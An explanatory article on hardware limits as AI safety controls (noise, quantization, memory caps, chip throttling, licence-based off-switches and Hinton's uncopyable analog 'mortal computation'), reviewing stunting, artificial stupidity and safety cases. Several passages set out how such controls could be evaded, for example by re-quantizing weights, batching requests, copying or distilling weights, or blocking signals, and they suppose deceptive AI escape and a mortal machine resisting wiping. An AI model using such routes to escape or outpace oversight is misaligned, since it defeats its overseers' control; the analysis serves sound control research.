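# Hardware Noise, Low Precision and Memory Limits as AI Safety Constraints

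## How noise, precision and memory enter an AI system

Some researchers propose making artificial intelligence safer by running it on chips that make random errors, round numbers coarsely, run slowly or have little memory. They hope such hardware would prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to make a biological weapon. The success of this approach depends on whether a limit removes an ability or only makes it more expensive to use, whether it weakens dangerous abilities more than useful ones or safeguards, and how long it lasts.

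### Multiplying by stored weights

The leading AI systems are neural networks. The best known are large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a non-linear function. The results, called activations, go to the next layer. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Running the trained network is called inference.

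Most of the computing in both training and inference is multiplying large tables of activations by large tables of weights, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026). A network may have tens to thousands of layers, and each table can easily be thousands of numbers wide.

If an AI system computes an output from the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with weights 0.90, -0.31 and 0.07, the sum is 0.90 - 0.62 + 0.21 = 0.49. Noise is random error in the physical computation, so the weight of 0.90 might be read as 0.92, or the total might be slightly off. Precision is the number of bits the machine uses for each number. With few bits, it has to replace -0.31 with the nearest value it can represent. Memory is the space available for the weights, the activations and the text the model is working on.

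### Number formats and rounding

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some bits give the exponent (how large the number is) and the rest give the significand (its digits). Four formats are common in work on AI. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing the arithmetic of graphics processors, gives the bit layouts of the three wider ones, and NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives the layout of the 4-bit format.

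| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Largest value | Storage for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 280 GB |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 140 GB |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 70 GB |
| FP4 (E2M1 variant) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 35 GB |

Each figure in the storage column is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each weight, so 70 billion weights take 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each and 35 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) each. FP32 has about seven decimal digits of precision, BF16 a little over two, and FP4 less than one.

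FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. These values alone would be useless for most weights, so small blocks of weights share a scale factor. The usual scale maps the largest weight in the block to 6. For the three weights above, the scale is 0.90 / 6 = 0.15. Dividing by it gives 6, -2.07 and 0.47, which round to 6, -2 and 0.5. Multiplying by 0.15 then gives 0.90, -0.30 and 0.075. With the same inputs as before, the sum is now 0.525 instead of 0.49, an error of about 7%.

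The rounding errors vary between weights. A weight of 0.03 in the same block would round to zero, and a weight of 0.74 would become 0.60 because the format has no value between 4 and 6. Smaller blocks reduce the errors because each large weight then makes the rounding coarser for fewer others. NVIDIA's format gives each block of 16 values its own 8-bit scale, which adds half a bit per weight, so the 35 GB in the table is closer to 39 GB. Quantization is the term for storing or computing a network's numbers in fewer bits.

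Chip makers and AI developers adopted low-precision formats to save circuitry and energy, not for safety. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran in 32-bit arithmetic, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips added 4-bit floating point in 2025. Lemieux and Overton explain that the circuitry for a multiplication grows with the square of the significand's width. Moving data takes even more energy than multiplying it. In the chip generation they tabulate, fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes roughly 270 times the energy of one 32-bit multiplication.

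Lemieux and Overton suggest that such crude arithmetic works because a network draws on so much data at once that no single number matters much, just as the exact colour of one pixel hardly matters to recognising a picture. They also describe a two-layer toy network that decides whether a number from 0 to 15 belongs to the Fibonacci sequence. One set of weights, trained in FP32, has values such as 2.661 and -4.151. Another uses only values that FP4 can hold, such as 1, -0.5 and -2. Both get all 16 cases right. This toy example proves little about large models, but it shows that different weights can carry out the same function, so lower-precision weights do not necessarily make a network's answers less accurate.

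Training is more sensitive to low precision than inference because it adjusts the weights in tiny steps. Near 0.90, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.004 apart. An adjustment of 0.001 is less than half that gap, so it rounds away and the weight never changes, however many times the algorithm repeats it. Developers therefore typically keep a master copy of the weights in a wider format and use narrow copies for the multiplications. NVIDIA did the same in its 4-bit training run, so a label such as "4-bit" describes most of the arithmetic in a system but seldom all of it.

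### Fixed and changing noise

With digital rounding, the same operation on the same numbers gives the same error every time. Random error matters most on machines that compute with physical quantities instead of bits. The main example is analog in-memory computing, which stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device and does the multiplication in the memory itself.

*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The devices sit in a grid. A converter turns each input into a voltage and applies it to a row. Each device multiplies that voltage by its conductance to produce a current, and the currents in each column add up. A second converter turns each total back into a digital number. This saves time and energy because the weights never have to travel to a separate processor.

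Error enters at every stage. The converters round their inputs and outputs, and the devices do not hold exactly the values the circuit wrote. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) names these two as the dominant sources. To write a weight, the circuit sets the device, reads it back and corrects it until the value is close enough. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) reports doing this to a tolerance of 1%. If a device that should hold 0.90 ends up at 0.91, it will give roughly 0.91 each time the network runs. This is fixed noise, an error that chance sets once and that then stays the same.

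The device also has noise that changes over time. One reading may give 0.908 and the next 0.913, an effect known as read noise. In phase-change devices, which store a value in the arrangement of a material's atoms, the conductance also gradually falls, which engineers call drift.

Fixed and changing noise need different remedies. Measurements in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) show that shorter readings are noisier, so an operator can reduce read noise and recover some accuracy by having the circuit take longer over each reading. Longer or repeated readings do not reduce the fixed part, since a hundred readings of 0.91 average to 0.91. Averaging does not correct drift either, because drift runs in one direction. Engineers could build more precise circuits, but Büchel and colleagues note that the power and area an analog circuit needs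 grow exponentially with its precision.

They instead use hardware-aware training, which exposes the network to simulated or real hardware errors during training so that it learns weights that still work when they are slightly wrong. In their version, an existing language model writes the training text, and the analog model learns to imitate that model's outputs on it, a technique called distillation. Distillation can transfer an ability without anyone copying the weights, so it matters for any safety proposal that relies on knowledge staying inside one machine.

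Neuromorphic hardware is related to analog computing and easily confused with it. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) describes processors built as networks of artificial neurons and synapses, with memory beside or inside the computing elements. Many of them communicate by spikes, brief signals that a unit sends only when something happens. Intel's Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and IBM's older TrueNorth are digital, while BrainScaleS-2 from Heidelberg University and IBM's HERMES mix analog and digital circuits. A rule that favoured neuromorphic chips to get brain-like noise would therefore get it from only some of them.

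### Weight memory, working memory and external memory

A language model has several kinds of memory, and a shortage in one has quite different effects from a shortage in another. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what a model holds in its weights, what it holds while working, and what it stores externally.

Weight memory stores everything the model learned in training. It stays the same from one conversation to the next, and it is large. The 70-billion-weight model in the table is mid-sized by current standards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, an open-weight model from November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

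Working memory consists of the model's internal activations during a task and the text in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at once. Most of the hardware demand comes from the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token (roughly a short word) so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at 16 bits, Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate a cache of 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at about 128,000, or around a third of a megabyte per token. The Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog gives that model's context window as 1 million tokens.

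Models now write much of the text in their context windows. Before answering a hard question, many write out their reasoning as text, called a chain of thought. This lets the model record intermediate results and read them again later, and a person can usually read them too.

External memory is anything outside the model that it can write to and read later, such as notes, files or databases. It costs little, can outlast a session, and does not depend on the chip's memory capacity. Anyone who tries to limit an AI with a small context window therefore also has to check where else it can store information.

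Classifications of memory vary. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) groups the key-value cache with the weights as "parametric" memory, since both are internal to the model. It also notes that such memory ranges from caches that last one session to lasting changes in the weights. For restricting a system, how long a memory store lasts probably matters more than where it sits. Wiping the cache after every task makes the model forget that task but removes nothing it learned in training.

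### Worse answers or fewer answers

A hardware limit can lower the quality of each answer, or it can reduce the number of answers per hour without changing the answers themselves. Much of the evidence on hardware limits is mainly about one of these effects.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, treat an AI system's capability as depending on both the quality of its output and the rate at which it produces tokens. They use "throttling" to mean cutting a chip's available resources while it runs. They point out that a throttled system can either give the same answers more slowly or keep up its pace by switching to a weaker model, which makes the answers worse.

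By rough arithmetic, a limit on precision alone would make a model run faster, while a limit on memory speed would slow it down. To write one token for a single user, a chip running the 70-billion-weight model has to read all 140 GB of weights from memory. NVIDIA's B200 reads 8 TB per second, by Patel and Singh's figures, which caps the output at about 57 tokens a second. Cutting the memory's speed to an eighth lowers the cap to about 7 without changing the words produced. Rounding the weights to 4 bits leaves only 35 GB to read, which raises the cap to nearly 230 tokens a second, though the answers may get somewhat worse.

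A shortage of memory can reduce either the quality of an AI system's output or its speed, depending on how the operator responds. If a chip has room for only 48 GB, the operator could round the weights to 4 bits or pick a smaller model, which would lower quality to some degree. Or the operator could keep the full 16-bit weights on a disk and stream them through the chip for every token. If the disk delivers 10 GB per second, each token takes 14 seconds. That is too slow for conversation, but the answer is the same as it would be on a machine with enough memory.

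There is also a tradeoff between speed and answer quality. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes about three minutes at 57 tokens a second and more than twenty at 7, so a slow machine with a deadline may have to answer before it has finished reasoning. An intruder trying to use a software flaw before the owner repairs it faces such a deadline, but someone planning a biological weapon over several months mostly does not. Where noise differs from run to run, an operator with time to spare can also improve quality by asking the same question many times and keeping the most common answer.

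## The case for capping an AI by restricting its hardware

Developers mostly try to make AI systems safe with software. They train models to refuse harmful requests, filter what the models read and write, and decide which files and tools they may use. Ma and Forzani argue that a capable model can get around all of these safeguards. Safety training changes what a model tends to do but leaves its abilities intact, so the right prompt can still bring them out. Restricting access works better, but an agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) needs broad access to be useful, and it can misuse any access it has. The agent also runs on the same machine as the software that restricts it, so it may find a way to change that software's settings.

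A limit built into the chip works the same way on an obedient model, a deceptive one and one that a criminal has stolen. Slow memory, for example, slows down every program that depends on it, whatever the program is for. The limit therefore doesn't require researchers to check a model's intentions, which they can't yet do reliably. A model might persuade a person or break into an operating system, but neither would let it change a circuit that has no software controls.

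### Stunting and its dilemma

The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability. He called it stunting, which means limiting an AI's cognitive abilities to control it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes stunting simply as running the AI on inferior hardware, but Bostrom's term is broader. The legal scholar John Danaher's 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives slow hardware, a smaller memory and restricted data as examples.

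Bostrom thought stunting would be hard to get right, because an AI stunted too much would be just another dumb piece of software, and one stunted too little would be clever enough to overcome its handicap. Stunting can work only if an AI needs less ability to be useful than to be dangerous. That seems likely for a system that sorts invoices, but much less likely for one that finds flaws in software, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it require the same ability.

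He was also sceptical of restricting data. An AI that knew only facts about peptide chemistry might still work out a good deal about the rest of the world, because narrow data can carry clues about other subjects and a clever reasoner needs few of them. Hardware limits are less vulnerable to this problem because a slow processor with little memory limits how much the AI can infer from those clues.

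*Superintelligence 13*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that an unconstrained AI can overtake a stunted one as soon as another developer is less careful. The guide compares controls like stunting to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for better solutions.

How much time could stunting gain? Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a simple model. A simulated agent makes progress by testing hypotheses, and every test takes the same time. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a random pick is productive with probability r. The chance that a given test is productive is therefore

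β + (1 − β)r.

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91% of its tests and an agent with β = 0.1 in 19%, so the cleverer agent is 4.8 times as fast. The ratio approaches 9 as productive hypotheses become rarer. In Luuk's simulations of research with many dead ends, the ratio was 8.6 when tests were quick, as in software, and 8.9 when they were slow, as in a physical laboratory. Reducing the cleverer agent to the other's level would thus make the same progress take nearly nine times as long. The simulations illustrate an argument and don't measure any actual AI, but they support the view that lower intelligence causes real delay.

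Luuk nevertheless prefers to limit what an AI can do and what it knows, rather than its intelligence. Adding ten steps that needed outside authorisation cut the cleverer agent's lead in the software setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because that agent wasted little time on dead ends and so waiting took up a larger share of its total time. Luuk also argues that if an AI improves itself very quickly, no operator can reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, other controls have time to work. This argument is weaker against hardware limits, because an operator can install them before the AI starts improving. It is harder to answer Luuk's other objection, that limiting an AI's intelligence does not prevent harm that takes little intelligence, for instance when the AI follows a known recipe or already controls important machinery.

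Another objection is ethical and applies only if an AI can be wronged. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company that rolls back the abilities of an AI called Emma whenever they grow too fast, and impairs her capacity to improve herself, for reasons that do not benefit her. Doing this to a human would be wrong, so the company would need to justify doing it to Emma. Slower hardware is perhaps the mildest such restriction, since Emma could still think all the same thoughts but would take longer to reach them.

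### Artificial stupidity

Bostrom did not say how much memory or speed would be safe. Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy tried to, first in a longer paper, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), and then in a journal article, *Artificial Stupidity* (2020). They use "artificial stupidity" to mean deliberately limiting an AI so that it matches human ability at a task. Video game designers already did this, for example by making computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and keep it at or below the level of an average human.

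They recommend about 10 Mb of long-term storage and call anything above 10 Gb unsafe. The lower figure comes from Alan Turing's writing about a machine that could pass for human in conversation. The upper one is based on the English Wikipedia, whose compressed text they put at about 12 Gb, because a machine with that much storage could permanently keep an encyclopedia of human knowledge. They would limit short-term memory to two or three 64-bit pointers, which are addresses of items in long-term storage. They base this limit on the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can hold about seven items in mind. They would also add delays, such as 100 milliseconds to process a complex image and longer pauses for decisions where the best option is less certain.

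The 10 Mb figure comes from a misreading. In the passage that Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote, Turing says that engineers could build a storage capacity of 10⁷ binary digits with the techniques of 1950. He guessed that the conversation test might require up to 10⁹, a hundred times more.

The paper's units are also ambiguous. It equates 10⁷ bits with 10 Mb, so "b" should mean bits. But it prices the storage of a human brain, 10¹⁵ bits, at $50,000, using a hard-drive cost of $0.05 per "Gb" from a source that lists prices per gigabyte. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so the correct price would be about $6,250. The 10 Gb limit could therefore be off by a factor of eight, depending on the intended unit.

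A 10 Gb memory limit allows 2.5 billion weights at 4 bits each if "Gb" means gigabits, or 20 billion if it means gigabytes. At the same precision, a 70-billion-weight model takes 280 gigabits, 28 times the stricter, gigabit limit. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, takes 11,200 gigabits, or 1,120 times that limit. The rule would ban the leading language models while allowing small ones.

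The Wikipedia comparison doesn't show whether those small models would be safe. The size of a text file determines how much text it holds, but how much ability fits into 2.5 billion weights depends on how well they are trained. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge something similar when they suggest that an AGI might store information much more concisely than a brain does. Any safe limit on storage would therefore have to shrink as training methods improved.

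The limit on short-term memory is much stricter. Three pointers take up 24 bytes, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stores about a third of a megabyte in its key-value cache for every token, more than 13,000 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a pointer only gives the address of an item, which can be larger. But a language model that could take in only two or three words at once could not follow an ordinary sentence. For this kind of AI, the proposed limit would remove the danger by making the system useless, which is one side of Bostrom's dilemma.

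Following Bostrom, Trazzi and Yampolskiy distinguish between speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, and quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Restricting hardware addresses speed, but a slowed AI could still be smarter than a human, just as a chess grandmaster who has to wait a minute before each move still plays better than a beginner. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore assume that additional software limits would keep the AI from becoming superhuman in quality, upgrading its own hardware or buying computing power online. Their proposal thus still relies on software limits, a dependence that restricting hardware was meant to avoid.

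Their 2018 paper lists other weaknesses. The design assumes that the first AGI will be a set of neural networks emulating parts of the human brain, whereas today's leading systems are language models that learned mostly from text. An AI under such heavy constraints may not be able to show general intelligence. The design also offers no way to build a safe superintelligence later.

### Throttling a chip while it runs

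A permanent limit makes an AI less useful even when it is doing nothing wrong. Ma and Forzani propose a chip that normally runs at full speed and slows down when something looks dangerous. This avoids much of Bostrom's dilemma, because the AI stays useful until someone has a reason to restrict it.

They assume a strong adversary, which may be an advanced AI running as an agent, a malicious person, or both together. The AI can run any code, interact with the operating system and rewrite the low-level programs that do its calculations. The person may physically possess the chip. But neither can alter the chip's circuits, and the circuits that control the throttle have no connection to software.

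The throttle acts on the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. Each of a GPU's many cores has a small, fast store called shared memory, divided into banks that the core can read at the same time. All the cores also use a larger store, the L2 cache, which keeps copies of recently used data so that the cores fetch less from the much slower main memory. Ma and Forzani compared ten kinds of restriction, including slower clocks, and chose four that would be cheap to build and easy to control. They simulated an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, and cut each resource in steps down to one-eighth of normal or, for latency, raised the delay to eight times normal.

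| Control | Deepest setting | Speed lost reading a prompt | Speed lost generating text | Added flip-flops | Time to settle while reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | New data can enter 2 of the cache's 16 sections | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | about 80,000 cycles |
| L2 latency | The cache takes eight times as long to answer | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | no figure |
| L2 bandwidth | The cache sends answers at an eighth of the usual rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles |
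| Shared-memory ports | A core can reach 4 banks at once instead of 32 | 63% | 17% | none | about 5,000 cycles |

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, so even 10,000 of them take up a negligible share of a chip with billions of transistors. The controls are also easy to build because they reuse familiar designs. Intel's processors, for instance, already restrict which parts of a cache a program may fill, so that one program does not crowd out another.

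The controls also act quickly. The control on cache size takes the longest to settle, about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed of 1,410 million cycles a second. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a mistake. This control is slower because the chip leaves old data in the closed sections of the cache until new data has replaced what the program is using.

Reading a prompt and generating text respond to different controls because they use memory differently. In the main tests, the model read a prompt of 4,096 tokens all at once, so each weight the chip fetched served 4,096 tokens. That gives the cores enough arithmetic to do while they wait for data, so a longer delay hardly matters. But the cores reuse the same data many times, and if the cache is too small to hold it, they have to fetch it repeatedly from main memory.

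In the generation test, the chip wrote one token at a time for each of 128 requests, so it used each weight for only 128 tokens per step. The cores then have too little arithmetic to do while they wait for data, so a longer delay leaves them idle. Cache size makes almost no difference because generation keeps much less data in the cache for reuse.

An operator who wants to slow both reading and generation therefore needs at least two of the controls. As the number of tokens the chip handles together rises past roughly 500 to 1,000, generation starts to behave like reading, and added latency loses its effect. An AI that could bundle a thousand requests might avoid much of the delay unless the operator also restricted the cache size or bandwidth. Using several controls at once usually slows the chip by less than the product of their separate effects, because one bottleneck tends to mask another.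 Some combinations slow it by more. For example, a smaller L2 cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory as well has a greater effect.

The same settings had much less effect on six other GPU programs, from areas such as graphics and scientific computing, although one of them also slowed considerably when it lost shared-memory ports. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything. The memory controls can therefore restrict language models with much less effect on most other software, but they restrict harmless requests along with dangerous ones.

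All of these results come from simulation, and the researchers estimated the results for whole models by adding up parts they had simulated separately. They argue that an AI could gain little by rewriting its code for the throttled chip, because the code they tested already adapts to the available resources. This is plausible, but they did not have an AI try it. That would be worth testing, because the adversary they assume is allowed to rewrite this code.

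### What a fivefold slowdown achieves

Suppose a model generates 50 tokens a second and needs an hour, or 180,000 tokens, to finish a task. Cutting its speed by 80%, to 10 tokens a second, makes the task take five hours but does not lower the quality of each token.

A real agent would often be delayed less, since it also reads documents and waits for other programs. If it spent 30 minutes of the hour generating, 20 reading and 10 waiting, added L2 latency would stretch the generating to 150 minutes and barely affect the rest, so the task would take about three hours.

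Ma and Forzani argue that such a delay gives people time to investigate. A few extra hours could let a security team that already suspects an attack disconnect the machine or change its passwords. But some harmful actions are very short. A command that deletes a database or sends out a stolen password might take 200 tokens, which the model writes in 4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Throttled to 10 tokens a second, it still writes faster than most people can read and finishes in 20 seconds, too soon for most people to notice and respond.

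Ma and Forzani also count on the AI becoming less dangerous if it switches to a weaker model to keep up its pace. The hardware doesn't force this switch, which happens only if the AI or its operator cares more about speed than quality. An AI with a harmful goal and no deadline would do better to work slowly.

If the throttled speed depends mainly on how much weight data the chip has to move, rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits could bring the model in the example from 10 tokens a second back up to as many as 40. Its answers might get only a little worse, because it would be the same model with less precise weights. The throttle reliably slows the chip, but whether the AI becomes less capable depends on how it or its operator responds.

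### Who slows the chip down

Ma and Forzani assume that the silicon is unaltered and that the throttle receives a trustworthy signal to act. They leave detecting dangerous behaviour to other researchers but sketch two ways to do it. A circuit on the chip could classify what the model is doing, which would require advances in understanding how models work internally. Alternatively, a trusted outside authority could send a signal that the chip would verify cryptographically.

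A throttle applied only after someone notices a problem loses part of the appeal of hardware limits. It works regardless of the model's goals, but there is no warning if the model behaves well until the crucial moment. A permanent limit, such as the one Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose, does not depend on detection, but it makes the system less useful all the time.

Cryptographic checks stop an attacker from forging the signal, but not from blocking it. Other designs address this by restricting the chip by default. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which stops a piece of essential circuitry from working unless the chip has valid permission to run. Cutting off communication would then shut the chip down, and an attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks to disable the security system.

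The same principle can slow a chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a variant in which a chip loses performance if nobody renews its licence. *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues for stopping the development of AGI and superintelligence, and includes several hardware controls. One is a "speed limit", a maximum rate at which a chip may run a model. Another is a licence for a fixed amount of computing, after which the user needs new permission.

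Licences of this kind solve the problem of blocked signals, but someone still has to decide when to withhold one. They also let whoever controls them switch off other people's computers, and a faulty security block could stop legitimate work. Ansari judges that enforcement built into hardware "remains largely theoretical". Petrie notes that new chips typically take years to design and manufacture, and longer still to replace the ones already in use.

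### Hardware limits in a safety case

A developer who relies on a hardware limit will have to convince others that it works. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) illustrates the main types of argument with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who couldn't steal it under any circumstances. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. In other arguments, the robber would not steal, or a credible expert has vouched for the diamond's safety.

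Unlike a model too small to do serious harm, a capable model on a throttled chip still has dangerous capabilities. If someone copies its weights to an ordinary chip, the model regains its full speed and becomes dangerous again. A safety case for throttling therefore has to cover the security of the weights as well as the design of the chip.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) expect early safety cases to rely mostly on inability, the argument that a system can't cause serious harm. Systems will eventually become capable of such harm, and developers will then have to argue that the systems won't cause it. Hardware limits are appealing at this point because they might let a developer use a capable model and still argue that the system as a whole can't do certain things.

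*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such arguments capability-limited claims. It separates limits that designers impose from outside, such as a missing network connection, from limits within the model itself. For either kind, the developer has to inspect the mechanism or have people try to defeat it. Throttling also fits what the paper calls an envelope-constrained claim, which is that a system is safe within tested conditions and moves to a safe or degraded state when it leaves them. To support that claim, the developer has to show both that the chip slows down and that the system's departure from tested conditions is detected.

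Because a throttle limits speed, any claim about what the AI can't do has to include a time. For instance, a developer might claim that a model on a chip at its lowest setting can't find a way to break into a certain program within 24 hours. A one-hour test would make the limit look stronger than it is. The developer may not need to run the test for a full day, because if the throttle cuts the speed to a fifth, an unthrottled chip produces the same number of tokens in 4.8 hours. The result would hold only for the tools and prompting methods tested. Buhl and colleagues list improvements made after a model's release as an open problem for safety cases, and such improvements could let the same model accomplish more with the same number of tokens. The developer would have to repeat the test as new methods appeared, even if the chip stayed the same.

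## The case for analog machines whose knowledge cannot be copied

Throttling a chip achieves little if someone can copy the model's weights to an unrestricted one. The neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton has described a system in which copied weights would be useless, because the network would learn on one particular analog device and work only there. He calls this mortal computation, since the knowledge dies with the hardware.

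The original purpose of these machines was to save energy. Hinton's lecture abstract, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, notes that digital computers need a lot of power and very precise manufacturing so that the same program runs identically on any of them. A machine that learns what to do could give up that guarantee and use irregular, low-power analog circuits, learning to get good results from whatever those circuits happen to do. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) goes further and argues that artificial general intelligence may require this kind of computing.

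The safety case is based on Hinton's account of why digital AI is dangerous. He thinks digital AI may soon be much more intelligent than people, who would then be unlikely to stop it if it tried to take control. He says chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person because thousands of identical copies can study different data and share what they learn. Machines that nobody can copy could not learn this way.

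### Learning one device's faults

The weights in the earlier example, 0.90, -0.31 and 0.07, give 0.49 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. If the second element on one analog device passes 20% more current than its setting should produce, training on that device adjusts the setting until the total is right, without ever measuring the fault. The setting ends up at about -0.258, which the faulty element turns into -0.31. On a device without the fault, the same settings give 0.59. A real network would have billions of elements, many with more complicated faults, and the errors could build up from layer to layer.

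Such a network is difficult to train. The usual algorithm, backpropagation, needs an accurate description of what each element does to send the error backward through the network, and nobody has such a description for an irregular device. In Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton explains a much simpler method: change one weight slightly, run a few hundred examples, and keep the change if the results improve. This would work on hardware that nobody understands, but with a billion weights it would be about a billion times slower than backpropagation.

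Hinton's own alternative to backpropagation is the Forward-Forward algorithm, from the 2022 paper in which he introduced mortal computation. The network is trained on real and fake examples, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the fake ones, so no error has to travel backward through unmeasured circuits. But Hinton acknowledged in the abstract of a Cambridge lecture (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023) that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

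### Averaging weights and teaching

Suppose two digital copies of a model read different books. One calculates that a weight should rise by 0.02, and the other calculates that it should fall by 0.01. Both change it by the average, a rise of 0.005, and do the same for every other weight, so each copy also benefits from the book it did not read.

This works because the copies are identical, so a given weight does the same job in both. In two networks that learned separately, that weight might help to recognise edges in one and faces in the other, and averaging would damage both. The owner of digital networks can avoid this problem by starting them all from one copy. Mortal machines can't be copied, so their owner has to transfer knowledge by training one machine to imitate another's outputs.

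Hinton compares the two methods by the number of bits they transfer. In a 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimated that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. A sentence carries only a few hundred bits, according to an interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of notes on his views. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes just under 17 bits, so a 20-token sentence carries at most about 330 bits, which is consistent with that figure.

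At 300 bits per sentence, a trillion bits is 3.3 billion sentences. Speaking one every five seconds, without a break, would take more than 500 years. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of averaging, since many of the weight changes are redundant or noisy, so they contain less than a trillion bits of useful knowledge. Even so, the gap is so large that teaching would still be much slower than averaging for machines that communicated at human speed.

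### What one machine could still do

If Hinton is right, a thief would have to steal the machine itself instead of downloading a file, and its developer could not publish the weights in any useful form. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he called publishing the weights of large models "crazy", because other people can then retrain them to do harm. An AI trying to escape its operators could not simply send itself to another computer, and destroying the device would destroy what it had learned. Anyone who wanted a thousand such machines would have to train or teach each one.

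None of this makes a single machine less capable. Human brains are mortal in Hinton's sense, and people have designed nuclear weapons. A lone machine would have less experience to learn from than a thousand digital copies, but it might still have far more than a person. Hinton told Mounk that people live for only about two billion seconds. A machine that took in experience a thousand times as fast would take in a lifetime's worth in about 23 days. Even if the machine's knowledge could not be copied, the software it wrote could be, so it might still release a computer virus.

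Mortality might make some risks worse. Operators can restore a wiped digital model from a backup, but wiping a mortal machine would permanently destroy its expensive training. Its operators might therefore hesitate to wipe it, and an AI that wanted to survive would have more reason to resist. Hinton suggests that digital AIs should be less susceptible to religion and war because they are immortal and did not evolve.

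A sufficiently capable mortal machine would therefore still need another safeguard. By August 2025 Hinton was urging companies to build concern for people into their AI models, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (2025). That safeguard concerns an AI's goals, so it would matter just as much for an analog machine as for a digital one.

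### Teaching a digital student

Hinton's account includes a way around uncopyable weights. The teaching he describes is distillation, and the student could be digital. Its weights would then be an ordinary file, so after one slow transfer, anyone with the file could make as many copies as they liked.

The student can also learn more from each example than Hinton's figure for a sentence implies. Suppose a teacher gives a picture a 90% probability of showing a cat, 9% a dog and 1% a car. The student can learn from these probabilities that this cat looks somewhat like a dog, which it could not learn from the word "cat" alone. A language model can likewise supply a probability for every possible next token.

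Machines can also teach faster than people talk. The 3.3 billion sentences come to about 67 billion tokens, which a B200 would take 37 years to write at 57 tokens a second. A machine that could produce a thousand such streams at once would finish in two weeks. Hinton told Mounk that the Chinese company DeepSeek may already have benefited from distilling bigger models.

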